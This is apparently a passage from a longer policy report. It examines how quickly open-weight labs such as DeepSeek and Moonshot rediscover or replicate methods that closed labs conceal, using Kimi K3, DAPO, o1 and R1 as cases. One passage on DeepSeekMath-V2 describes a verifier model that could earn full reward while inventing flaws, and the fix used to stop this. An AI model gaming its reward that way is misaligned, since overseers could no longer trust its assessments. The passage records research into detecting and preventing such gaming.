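A small change made this design much better suited to the chips. To process 16 tokens together, the chip has to divide by the fraction of an entry's value that remains after all of them. In Moonshot's earlier version, a single token could fade an entry almost to zero, and the result could then be too large for the 16-bit numbers used in training, so part of the calculation had to use a slower method. In K3, an entry always keeps at least e⁻⁵, or 0.67 percent, of its value from one token to the next. Over 16 tokens the divisor can't fall below e⁻⁸⁰, and dividing by that gives at most about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which fits. Diogenes points out in *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the release, that only the range of one quantity changed,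 not the algorithm. The new rule takes up a few lines in a public code library, which is about the size of the secrets Amodei worried about.

Moonshot also explains how it spread work among K3's 896 experts, of which 16 handle each token. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the chip that holds it delays all the others. DeepSeek had published a remedy with V3. It lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones by the same small, fixed step. With nearly 900 experts, a small step corrects the imbalance too slowly and a large one overshoots. Moonshot instead uses all the scores in a batch to calculate the adjustment that would give each expert an equal share of the tokens.

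An independent programmer tested how complete the description is by writing an implementation from the report (Rots, 2026, *Kimi K3*). His version has 2.778 trillion parameters, with 104.1 billion active for each token, close to Moonshot's published figures of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. He had to work out values for nine fields left blank in the report's main specification table. He trained only a tiny version, with about 20 million parameters, and did not try to reproduce any of K3's scores because Moonshot's training data and internal tests were unavailable. His work shows that an outsider can rebuild the design, but it does not test whether one could train a comparable model with it.

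Even careful readers of a technical report can disagree about the design it describes. Codepointer says K3 halves the width of each token's representation before choosing the experts, while Rots says it chooses them from the full-width version. Anyone can settle the question by checking the code released with the weights, so releasing a model can clarify what its report leaves unclear.

### Post-training and the code around the model

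After pre-training, Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on examples. It then used reinforcement learning to make nine specialist models, one for each combination of three domains (general reasoning, general agent tasks and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Finally, it combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. DeepSeek describes much the same sequence for V4, where distillation replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. Two labs have therefore published the general plan for post-training a leading open model.

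Moonshot also describes the practical difficulties of training on agent tasks. A model learning to program may need hours to edit files and run tests, and if the training system waits for the slowest attempt, thousands of chips sit idle. K3's system waits until a set share of attempts has finished, pauses the rest, updates the model and resumes the paused attempts later. Different versions of the model may therefore produce the beginning and end of one attempt. Moonshot limits how much each update can change the model's choice of each token, so that the model can still learn from these mixed attempts.

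Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Xu (2026) cites the report's figures in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. Training and testing used 51,219,741 sandboxes built from about 1.5 million software configurations. A sandbox could spend up to 98 percent of its time waiting for the model, so Moonshot's software freezes it while it waits and can restore it in as little as 49 milliseconds.

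That software, AgentENV, is one of the three infrastructure components that Moonshot has made public. Another, MoonEP, handles communication between experts on different chips. The third, FlashKDA, runs the new attention design. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3开放日*, FlashKDA processes prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as the existing public code on one type of Nvidia chip. Moonshot released all three under the permissive MIT licence. The weights have a stricter licence, which requires a separate agreement for companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year. That licence does not stop a competitor from using the ideas in the report.

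DeepSeek set the precedent in February 2025, when it released infrastructure code every day for a week. The releases included FlashMLA, which speeds up its attention design during text generation; DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts; and DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices of low-precision numbers. DeepSeek also described how its inference service divided work across chips. That April, it decided not to publish the complete inference engine because the engine was based on an old version of the open-source project vLLM and depended on DeepSeek's internal systems. It chose to contribute separate features to public projects instead. Others who want to run such models efficiently can therefore get many of the hard parts, but they still have to assemble a working service.

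### What the labs keep back

Moonshot says less about the scale of K3's training. Tencent Tech's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a guide to the report, notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips it used for the main training run, how many hours they ran or how many tokens K3 was trained on. Xu adds that the training data, reward models and full training pipeline are not all public. This fits with what Rots found when he tried to rebuild the model.

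K3's report omits the number of training tokens, though *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the previous generation, gave it as 15.5 trillion. Without that number, readers can't estimate K3's training compute using the common rule of thumb, which puts the number of training operations at six times the active parameters times the tokens. For Llama 3, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches Meta's own figure. For V4-Pro it gives about 10²⁵, even though DeepSeek's description of the training setup doesn't include GPU-hours.

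Secrecy about compute does little to protect K3's methods, because a reader can use Kimi Delta Attention without knowing how many chips Moonshot had. Labs protect more by withholding details of their training data. Meta gave the most detail about its data, which was about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent maths and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages, but it did not say which documents it used. DeepSeek gives no proportions for V4. It mentions filtering out automatically generated web pages, giving more weight to long documents such as scientific papers, and adding examples of agent work partway through training, but it does not explain how the filter works. A reader can therefore copy V4's learning rate to two digits but has to build a dataset almost from scratch.

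The omitted details about training data may be worth as much as everything the labs disclose about design. Liang estimated in 2024 how far Chinese labs trailed the leaders, and he attributed as much of the gap to data as to model design and training combined. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data for its OLMo models, but those models have been well behind the frontier, so outsiders can't learn from that data what a leading lab has learned about choosing text.

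AgentENV lets a reader run millions of sandboxed environments, but the reader still has to write the tasks and decide what to reward. Alibaba reports that Qwen3's reasoning stage used only 3,995 problems with checkable answers and raised the largest model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. Such a large gain from so few problems suggests that selecting them well is a valuable method, and Alibaba did not release the problems.

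A reader also cannot tell how much of a model's improvement comes from the published part. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to K3's architecture and "refined training and data recipes". Leiphone's *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些* notes that the report does not give the separate contribution of Attention Residuals, one of the main changes to the design. An earlier Moonshot paper found that Attention Residuals improved smaller models as much as using about 1.25 times the compute. If that held for K3, the other changes, including the undisclosed ones, would account for the remaining factor of two.

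Labs publish few of their failures, though these can be as useful as successes to someone with a limited budget. DeepSeek described two in its R1 paper. Rewarding each step of the model's reasoning did not work well at scale, and neither did having the model search through a tree of partial solutions. Many researchers suspected at the time that OpenAI's reasoning models relied on such techniques, so the disclosure probably saved some of them months of work. Reports also leave out skills that engineers may be unable to write down, such as recognising when a training run is going wrong.

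### A replication that fell short

One group has measured the cost of such omissions. Yu and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to reproduce R1's reinforcement learning and published the result as *DAPO*, two months after the R1 paper. They used GRPO, which DeepSeek had described in full. The model writes a group of answers to one problem and each answer gets a reward r, for instance 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Its advantage A is how far it stands above or below the rest of the group:

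A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones. A "clip" keeps training stable by removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20 percent, in one update.

The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 percent on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning on the same model. With plain GRPO, the team reached 30. It then added five techniques one after another:

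| Technique added | AIME score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 | – |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | A sound argument may simply have run out of room |
| Raise the upper clip from 20 to 28 percent | 38 | Unlikely tokens can become common faster |
| Penalise excess length gradually | 41 | The model learns to finish in time without a sudden penalty |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | Averaging by answer gives each token in a long answer too little influence |
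| Skip problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | Every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them |

The last row accounts for 8 of the 20 points. As the model improves, there are more problems it gets right on every attempt, so under plain GRPO a growing share of each batch contributes nothing to its training. The clip matters because a limit of 20 percent lets a token with a probability of 1 percent rise to only 1.2 percent in one update, which makes it hard for the model to take up an unusual line of reasoning.

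The team's final score was higher than DeepSeek's, and reaching it took half as many training steps. The team published its techniques, its code and a set of about 17,000 problems. The omissions in DeepSeek's paper had lowered a capable team's score on this test by 17 points, but this release made up for them only two months later.

DeepSeek later disclosed in the *Nature* version that it had set the clip for R1's first round of reinforcement learning at 10, or 1,000 percent, and that lower values could harm performance. ByteDance and Tsinghua had already encountered the same problem and found their own solution, so anyone who had read *DAPO* knew by then that the usual clip was too tight.

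The case is only a partial guide to other methods. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, and DeepSeek's score showed the team that a better result was possible. Someone trying to reconstruct Moonshot's reward for a day-long programming task cannot tell as reliably whether they have succeeded.

### Publishers that complete each other's work

*DAPO* suggests that premise 2 can hold even if no single lab publishes everything. If DeepSeek publishes an algorithm and ByteDance publishes the settings that make it work, a reader has both.

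Large models now combine methods published by many labs. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from South Korea's SK Telecom, describes a model with 688 billion parameters. The model uses DeepSeek's memory-saving attention and adds an output gate, published by Alibaba's researchers, that made training more stable. SK Telecom chose 64 attention heads based on an experiment Moonshot had already run. Moonshot's report on its own K2 model found that doubling the number to 128 improved the model only slightly and made long texts take much more computation to process.

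The publishing labs borrow from each other too. K3 uses DeepSeek's attention design in its 24 full-attention layers and an Nvidia technique that halves the width of the data sent to most experts. DeepSeek took up the Muon optimiser for V4 after Moonshot had shown that it worked for large models. It also adopted hyper-connections, a ByteDance idea for widening the channel that carries information from layer to layer. In deep networks these often made training unstable, because the signal could grow at each layer. The V4 report describes both ByteDance's idea and DeepSeek's fix, which requires the numbers in each row and column of the matrix that mixes the signal to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that the matrix can't amplify it.

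DeepSeek credits OpenAI, a closed lab, for the limit on extreme values that helped to stabilise V4's training. OpenAI had used this limit in gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. A lab that keeps its best methods secret can thus reveal some useful ones through a lesser model.

### How fast outsiders build on a method

Moonshot published Attention Residuals in March 2026, four months before it released K3. In a standard transformer, each layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. With Attention Residuals, a layer can give those outputs different weights, much as attention gives different weights to earlier words. K3 saves memory by grouping its layers into eight blocks and weighting the blocks instead of individual layers.

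An outside group had extended the method by May. In July, *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) proposed another variant and examined how K3 used the original. Its researchers extracted from K3's weights the 187 sets of numbers that determine which blocks a layer draws on, and found that one set has no effect because the first layer has only the input to draw on. Outsiders got the idea from Moonshot's report, and the weights let them study it in a model they could not have afforded to train.

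Work on Kimi Delta Attention took longer. Moonshot introduced it in October 2025, and *Complex KDA* (2026), an academic extension that used publicly funded European supercomputers, appeared the following September. These papers show that other researchers can understand and modify a published design within months. They are weaker evidence that anyone has used such a design to build a model that rivals K3. SK Telecom's model is better evidence of that, because its developers committed a very large training run to other companies' published methods.

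### Where premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is true of architecture. The publishing labs describe their designs in enough detail for others to rebuild them, and others can find most of what a report omits in the open weights. The premise is also largely true of optimisers, fixes for unstable training, and methods for running models efficiently, for which the labs have released working code as well as descriptions.

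Published reports describe reinforcement learning algorithms in enough detail for others to copy, although a reader may need papers from several labs to make them work. The reports mostly lack that detail for reward models, training tasks and data selection. No near-frontier developer in the table has published these fully enough to copy, and other publishers have not supplied the missing details. Failed experiments also remain mostly private.

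These differences affect how long secrecy can last. In the delay formula, the publication lag L can be short for architecture, since Moonshot described Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals months before it released K3. For R1's training settings, L was at least eight months. If DeepSeek or Moonshot never publishes a data-filtering method, L is infinite for that method. If a closed lab conceals such a method, a publishing lab that finds it independently will catch up, but everyone else must wait for a leak or find it themselves.

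## How publishing labs find methods that closed labs conceal

Premise 3 is that a publishing lab already knows, or soon finds, what the closed labs conceal. People who believe it usually cite DeepSeek's R1. The delay in that case was four months or more than a year, depending on when one starts counting.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of the first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) described the method only in outline. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers. Its charts showed o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning or let the model think for longer. The full o1 model solved 74 percent of the 2024 problems in a single attempt, against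 12 percent for the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems behind o1. It also showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, not the raw text. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for this. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on the reasoning. In Sequoia Capital's October 2024 interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown, one of o1's developers, compared hiding the chain of thought to withholding a model's weights.

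On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website. DeepSeek reported scores at o1-preview's level on two mathematics tests, published its own curve showing scores rising as the reasoning got longer, and let users read the reasoning in full. The same day, the online post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* rated the model stronger than o1-preview at maths, about equal at coding and weaker at other tasks. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek released the finished R1 with its weights and a technical report.

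However, DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an algorithm it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. GRPO scores each answer against others to the same question. When o1-preview came out, DeepSeek had not yet shown publicly that such training could produce a model to rival o1.

DeepSeek may already have been building a reasoning model when OpenAI released o1, in which case the release made little difference. Or the release may have persuaded DeepSeek to put far more compute behind an algorithm it already had. The ten-week gap makes it likely that some of the work was under way before September, but it doesn't show which account is right. This matters for secrecy because, if DeepSeek was already building such a model, OpenAI could have hidden o1 completely and the method would still have come out at about the same time.

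### When OpenAI had the method

The 130 days run from when outsiders saw the product, but OpenAI had the method earlier. The best evidence of when is Brown's recollection in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast from June 2025, that by October or November 2023 he was convinced the team had "very conclusive signs of life". This is one participant's memory from more than a year and a half later, but it fits a news report from the time. According to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors*, The Information reported on 22 November 2023 that OpenAI had made a breakthrough known as Q-star, a model that could solve maths problems it had not seen before.

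Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, gives a much earlier date. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says OpenAI really started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021. But Brown and his colleagues described years of research that often failed, so in 2021 OpenAI was only beginning to look for a method.

| Starting point | Date | Time until DeepSeek's R1 report |
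|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts developing the idea | 2021 | 3 to 4 years |
| OpenAI's researchers see that the method works | October or November 2023 | 14 to 15 months |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |

About ten of the 14 or 15 months passed before the release and four after it. Secrecy gained OpenAI about four months if it would otherwise have published when the product was ready, or 11 or 12 if it would otherwise have published three months after the method first worked. OpenAI therefore gained more time by keeping the model off the market than by hiding how it worked. The Q-star leak did not change this, since no rival released a comparable model in the next ten months.

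Few companies can wait that long again. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its main training phase. Buck thinks competition now forces companies to release models soon after they finish testing them. If so, the ten-month part of the delay has mostly gone, and only the part after release remains.

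### Knowing that it can be done

Rivals can save a lot of time just by learning that a method exists. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Once one lab makes a breakthrough, the others know it is possible and focus on reproducing it.

Knowing which idea to try saves a lab time because most research ideas fail. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for teaching a model to reason, only one of them works, and each takes three months to test. If the lab tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 16.5 months on average to find the one that works, compared with three months for a lab that already knows which idea to try.

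OpenAI had to make that choice without such help. Brown recalls that even after the good results of 2023, people at the company argued over whether reasoning deserved so much of their limited compute. One researcher left for a competing lab after the discovery but before the release of o1, believing that OpenAI was exaggerating the discovery's importance. When o1 came out, the competing lab changed its whole research agenda to pursue reasoning, and the researcher realised that their former colleagues might have been right. The researcher had known about the method for months, but the competing lab acted on it only after seeing OpenAI's results.

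In an older case from biology, DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins with unprecedented accuracy, but described its design only in general terms. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew roughly which kinds of components AlphaFold 2 used, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Epoch estimated from published charts that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method the same day the academic team published theirs, so nobody found out how long the team would have needed to close the gap on its own.

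Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Even if true, this didn't make the method public, because Anthropic is a closed lab. McGrew gives a longer timescale, saying that reasoning spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in "just a few months".

### Gold medals at the mathematics olympiad

The same pattern recurred with a harder problem, training models to write proofs. R1 learned largely from questions whose final answers a program could check. Checking only the conclusion isn't enough for a proof, because a model can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless announced that experimental models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs.

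OpenAI again disclosed only an outline. Its researchers said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks and more compute at inference time, without formal proof-checking software. They did not explain how they rewarded good proofs.

That November, DeepSeek published a method that does the same job. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began by collecting 17,503 competition problems and having an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians gave a sample of these proofs a score s of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. DeepSeek then trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's flaws and predicts the score. If the verifier predicts s′ and sets out its verdict in the required format,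 its reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

With this reward alone, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if it has invented the flaws it lists. To prevent this, DeepSeek used another model to check whether the flaws are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. On a set of test proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained just as accurate.

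The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of self-assessment)

The proof-writing model can still score 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rates the proof as worthless, but it gets nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. As the model improves, its mistakes become harder for the verifier to detect. DeepSeek therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used other runs to confirm any flaws it reported. By the last two rounds of training, this process had replaced the human graders.

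DeepSeek's model solved five of the six olympiad problems. It failed on the sixth, as OpenAI's model had. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found OpenAI's method, because OpenAI has not published it, but this hardly matters for premise 3.

The public therefore waited about four months after the olympiad, almost exactly as long as after o1-preview. This time, OpenAI's internal head start was probably not much longer than the public's wait. Alex Wei, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that the team had made "a mad dash" in the few months before the competition. But both cases involve the same publishing lab and the same subject, and in both DeepSeek could measure its progress on a public test. They are weaker evidence about methods whose success is harder to recognise.

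### What a product gives away

Rivals can also study how a released model behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its test results, outputs and response times may reveal part of its architecture. OpenAI's announcement of o1 described how the model noticed its mistakes and tried another approach, so rivals who read it knew what to look for in their own experiments. Hunter Lightman, another of o1's developers, had long been waiting to see a language model do this, and it helped convince him that the method worked. Brown said the behaviour emerged almost by itself once they let the model think for longer.

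But this gives a rival only the outline of a method, and working out the rest takes time even for the people who know it best. When OpenAI's researchers were training o1, they knew they wanted it to use tools, such as web search, while reasoning. McGrew says the idea was obvious but hard to implement, and that they needed six months to get it into a released model. A rival that had guessed the idea on the first day would still have had to do all that engineering.

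Products may also come to reveal less. Buck points out that companies increasingly sell complete applications, such as research assistants and coding agents, rather than direct access to a model. Users of these applications can't always distinguish what the model is doing from what the software around it is doing.

### People who move and people who talk

An employee who changes jobs can reveal more than any other source, including which settings worked and which experiments failed. According to Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, and one of the researchers behind o1 and its successor o3 now leads model development at Cursor, which makes programming software. With a team that large, a lab seems less likely to be able to restrict the details of a breakthrough to a few dozen people, as Leopold Aschenbrenner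 hoped.

McGrew describes an idea that moved between labs with an employee but took years to become usable. Before several researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, two people at OpenAI had worked on getting a model to operate a computer. One joined Anthropic, which later released such a feature, and the other developed OpenAI's equivalent, Operator. Both companies had to wait until their models could interpret images well enough.

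Methods also spread through gossip. Buck often hears news about one company from friends at another, and says researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets.

Most of this information reaches closed labs rather than publishing labs, so it does little to support premise 3. San Francisco gossip reaches other San Francisco companies first, and the largest of these are closed labs. Epoch similarly notes that labs benefit from being near competitors. It also estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A method can therefore become common knowledge among closed labs long before a Chinese publishing lab hears of it. However, each additional person or lab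 that knows the method makes a leak more likely.

### Distillation copies the ability

A lab can also skip the search for a method by training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch's estimate, to train smaller models, several of them from Alibaba's Qwen series. A small model learns only part of what a large one can do. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, while the models trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion.

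Closed labs accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, 10 million exchanges would total about 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

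Outsiders have some weak evidence of their own. Researchers can compare which words and phrases different models overuse, and these patterns suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

If the accusations are true, the accused labs gained some of Claude's abilities, but not Anthropic's methods. Even a million good answers don't show how the developer chose the training tasks or designed the rewards. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch cites, adds that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, so a lab that distils still has to learn how to do reinforcement learning at that scale.

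Distillation therefore gives premise 3 only limited support, because a publishing lab can't disclose a method it never learned. It can describe how it used the stronger model's outputs, but readers can do the same only if they also have access to a strong model. A closed lab could stop the practice by restricting its best models to chosen customers, although it would lose sales. A distilled model with open weights does, however, pass on the ability to anyone who downloads it.

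If R1 owed much to OpenAI's outputs, the 130 days would partly measure how fast DeepSeek could copy rather than rediscover. But OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that from the product. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team also got the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek described to work, after filling in the missing details.

### How much secret sauce is left?

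Buck's essay argues more broadly that closed labs have few important secrets to find. Buck estimated that a crystal ball showing about two and a half months into the future would be as useful to a safety researcher as a job inside a leading AI company. The median guess of the company employees Buck consulted was similar. Buck ranked architectures and algorithms as historically the least important things insiders know, below safety practices and the abilities of unreleased models.

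Buck's main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If closed labs also had much better methods, the gap would probably be larger. The essay lists some exceptions, including the reasoning method behind o1, which OpenAI apparently assumed, wrongly, that its competitors already knew about.

The figure of two and a half months measures how useful inside information is to Buck, who is well connected and already hears a lot of gossip, not how long a method stays secret. An engineer in another country might value the same information much more highly. The figure also covers only information relevant to safety, so it leaves out a trick that cuts the cost of training by a third, which could be worth a fortune to a rival.

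The argument from open-weight models is also weaker than it looks, as Buck partly concedes. Their developers probably relied a good deal on distillation, so their methods may be further behind than their scores suggest. Some readers replied that test scores overstate how good open models are, because their developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and may be less careful to keep test questions out of the training data. These readers expected a larger gap on other work. One of them still agreed with Buck that closed labs have few important secret methods, and attributed most of their lead to compute. Another reply was that an outsider would learn less from reading a lab's internal documents than from running experiments there. If so, some of the labs' advantage is experience, which a rival can't get by learning their secrets.

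### Secrets that nobody has heard of

We know about R1 and the olympiad because the secrets came out. Any list of such cases will leave out a method that a closed lab has kept hidden for five years.

Looking only at rediscovered methods can make secrets seem much shorter-lived than they are, because it leaves out the methods that are still secret. Suppose closed labs found 100 methods two years ago, and publishing labs rediscover half of them after four months and the other half after five years. Someone who studies the record today will find 50 cases, all with a delay of four months, and may conclude that secrets never last, even though the average delay for all 100 methods is 32 months.

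Outsiders rarely learn that a closed lab had already found a published method, but McGrew recalls such cases from his time at OpenAI. He would read academic papers and think, "Oh, they rediscovered this thing that we found a long time ago." He gives no examples or dates, so the delays could have been months or years. In 2025, he thought people outside the leading labs were probably no longer seeing the newer refinements to reasoning.

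Methods are most likely to stay secret when they leave no outward sign. For example, if a closed lab finds a better way to filter web pages, its next model will be somewhat better, but rivals may attribute the improvement to compute. Methods that work best at large scale can also be hard to find. Epoch notes that some innovations, including the transformer, bring larger gains as training compute grows. A lab that can afford only small experiments may test such a method, see little benefit and abandon it.

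The public record is also biased in the other direction, because labs can rediscover a method without announcing it, leaving outsiders to think only one lab has it. Buck reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla result, about how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on, before DeepMind made it public in 2022. Labs may therefore rediscover methods faster than the public record suggests, even if they are slower to disclose them.

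### Publishers who learned from closed labs

Publishing labs built much of their knowledge on papers from companies that now conceal their methods. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models and the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and they published a great deal of that work. Even for Q-star, Understanding AI argued that OpenAI had already revealed plenty of clues in its research.

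Shao and colleagues also drew on Google DeepMind's work to evaluate their olympiad model. They tested it partly on IMO-ProofBench, DeepMind's set of 60 proof problems, and graded its answers according to DeepMind's guidelines. A good test helps a lab reproduce someone else's result because it shows whether an experiment has helped.

R1 and DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore show how quickly a publishing lab can work after years of access to other labs' research. If closed labs share less, publishing labs will have less recent work to build on and could take longer to rediscover methods. In the delay formula, this secrecy would then remove other sources of disclosure and also lengthen the publisher's own rediscovery time, R, which the futility argument usually treats as fixed.

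This effect probably takes years to appear, and publishing labs can partly offset it by reading each other's reports. Closed labs also read these reports. Epoch observes that knowledge flows both ways, so more openness from DeepSeek or Moonshot also helps the companies they are trying to catch.

### Rediscovery with AI researchers

AI systems now do some of the work of finding methods, and they may be even better at rediscovering methods than at discovering new ones. A team of AI agents can try hundreds of variations on a training recipe if it has a clear target and an automatic test. After OpenAI published o1's AIME scores, its rivals had both. Agents have no such target when a lab hides an improvement in data filtering, so AI assistance may shorten the time a method stays secret much more if its results are public.

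Labs with more compute can run more agents and more of the experiments those agents propose. They can also use their best models internally before anyone else has access. In April 2026, Epoch judged the resulting gains noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become decisive within a few years. These labs could then pull further ahead even if their advantage in compute stayed the same.

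AI could make secret methods more valuable even if they stay secret for less time. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research at a publishing lab and triples it at a closed one. The publisher now takes two months to rediscover a method that used to take it four. But in those two months the closed lab makes as much progress as it used to make in six, so the publisher is 50% further behind when it finds the method.

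Some parts of research speed up less than others. Brown points out that if a model has to think about a problem for three weeks, an experiment to test the model takes at least three weeks, no matter how many researchers work on it. A lab reproducing someone else's method faces the same wait, although it can skip some of the failed attempts.

Buck expects that a company whose AI systems put it clearly ahead would also feel less pressure to release its best models, and might keep them for its own research. Its rivals would then lack the scores, visible behaviour and outputs that helped them catch up with o1. They would have to search for its methods without knowing what those methods could do, as everyone outside OpenAI did for the ten months before September 2024.

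## Capability gaps, compute and who can use a published method

Premise 4 is that readers can use what publishing labs disclose. Many people infer this from the short capability lag between the best closed and open-weight models, but a capability lag, the time by which one group's best model trails another's on the same tests, depends on much more than methods. A three-month lag therefore doesn't show that whatever closed labs conceal reaches everyone else within three months.

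### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the release of the open model's weights. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

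Epoch AI has a longer series, based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method puts models and tests on one scale, so researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. A model's expected score depends on how far its capability exceeds the test's difficulty. Epoch AI first estimated the average lag at three months. It now estimates four months for the period since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for single models are less certain than that average suggests. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 152, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159.

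Other estimates use narrower sets of tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *How far behind are open models?* separates nine public tests from eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

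| Test | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

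The lag on private tests is about twice as long as on public ones, probably because developers can tune their models for tests they can see. The general indexes may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag. For someone worried about misuse, the cybersecurity figure is more relevant than an average over many subjects.

### Why a lag isn't a secrecy delay

Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed lab releases a model, but the lab may have reached the same score earlier in private. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although closed labs had not become more secretive.

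DeepSeek released R1's weights and report on the same day, so R1's lag of 130 days is also how long the public waited for a reasoning method after o1-preview. The two figures differ for Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind the frontier at release, because Moonshot had published the model's main attention design nine months earlier.

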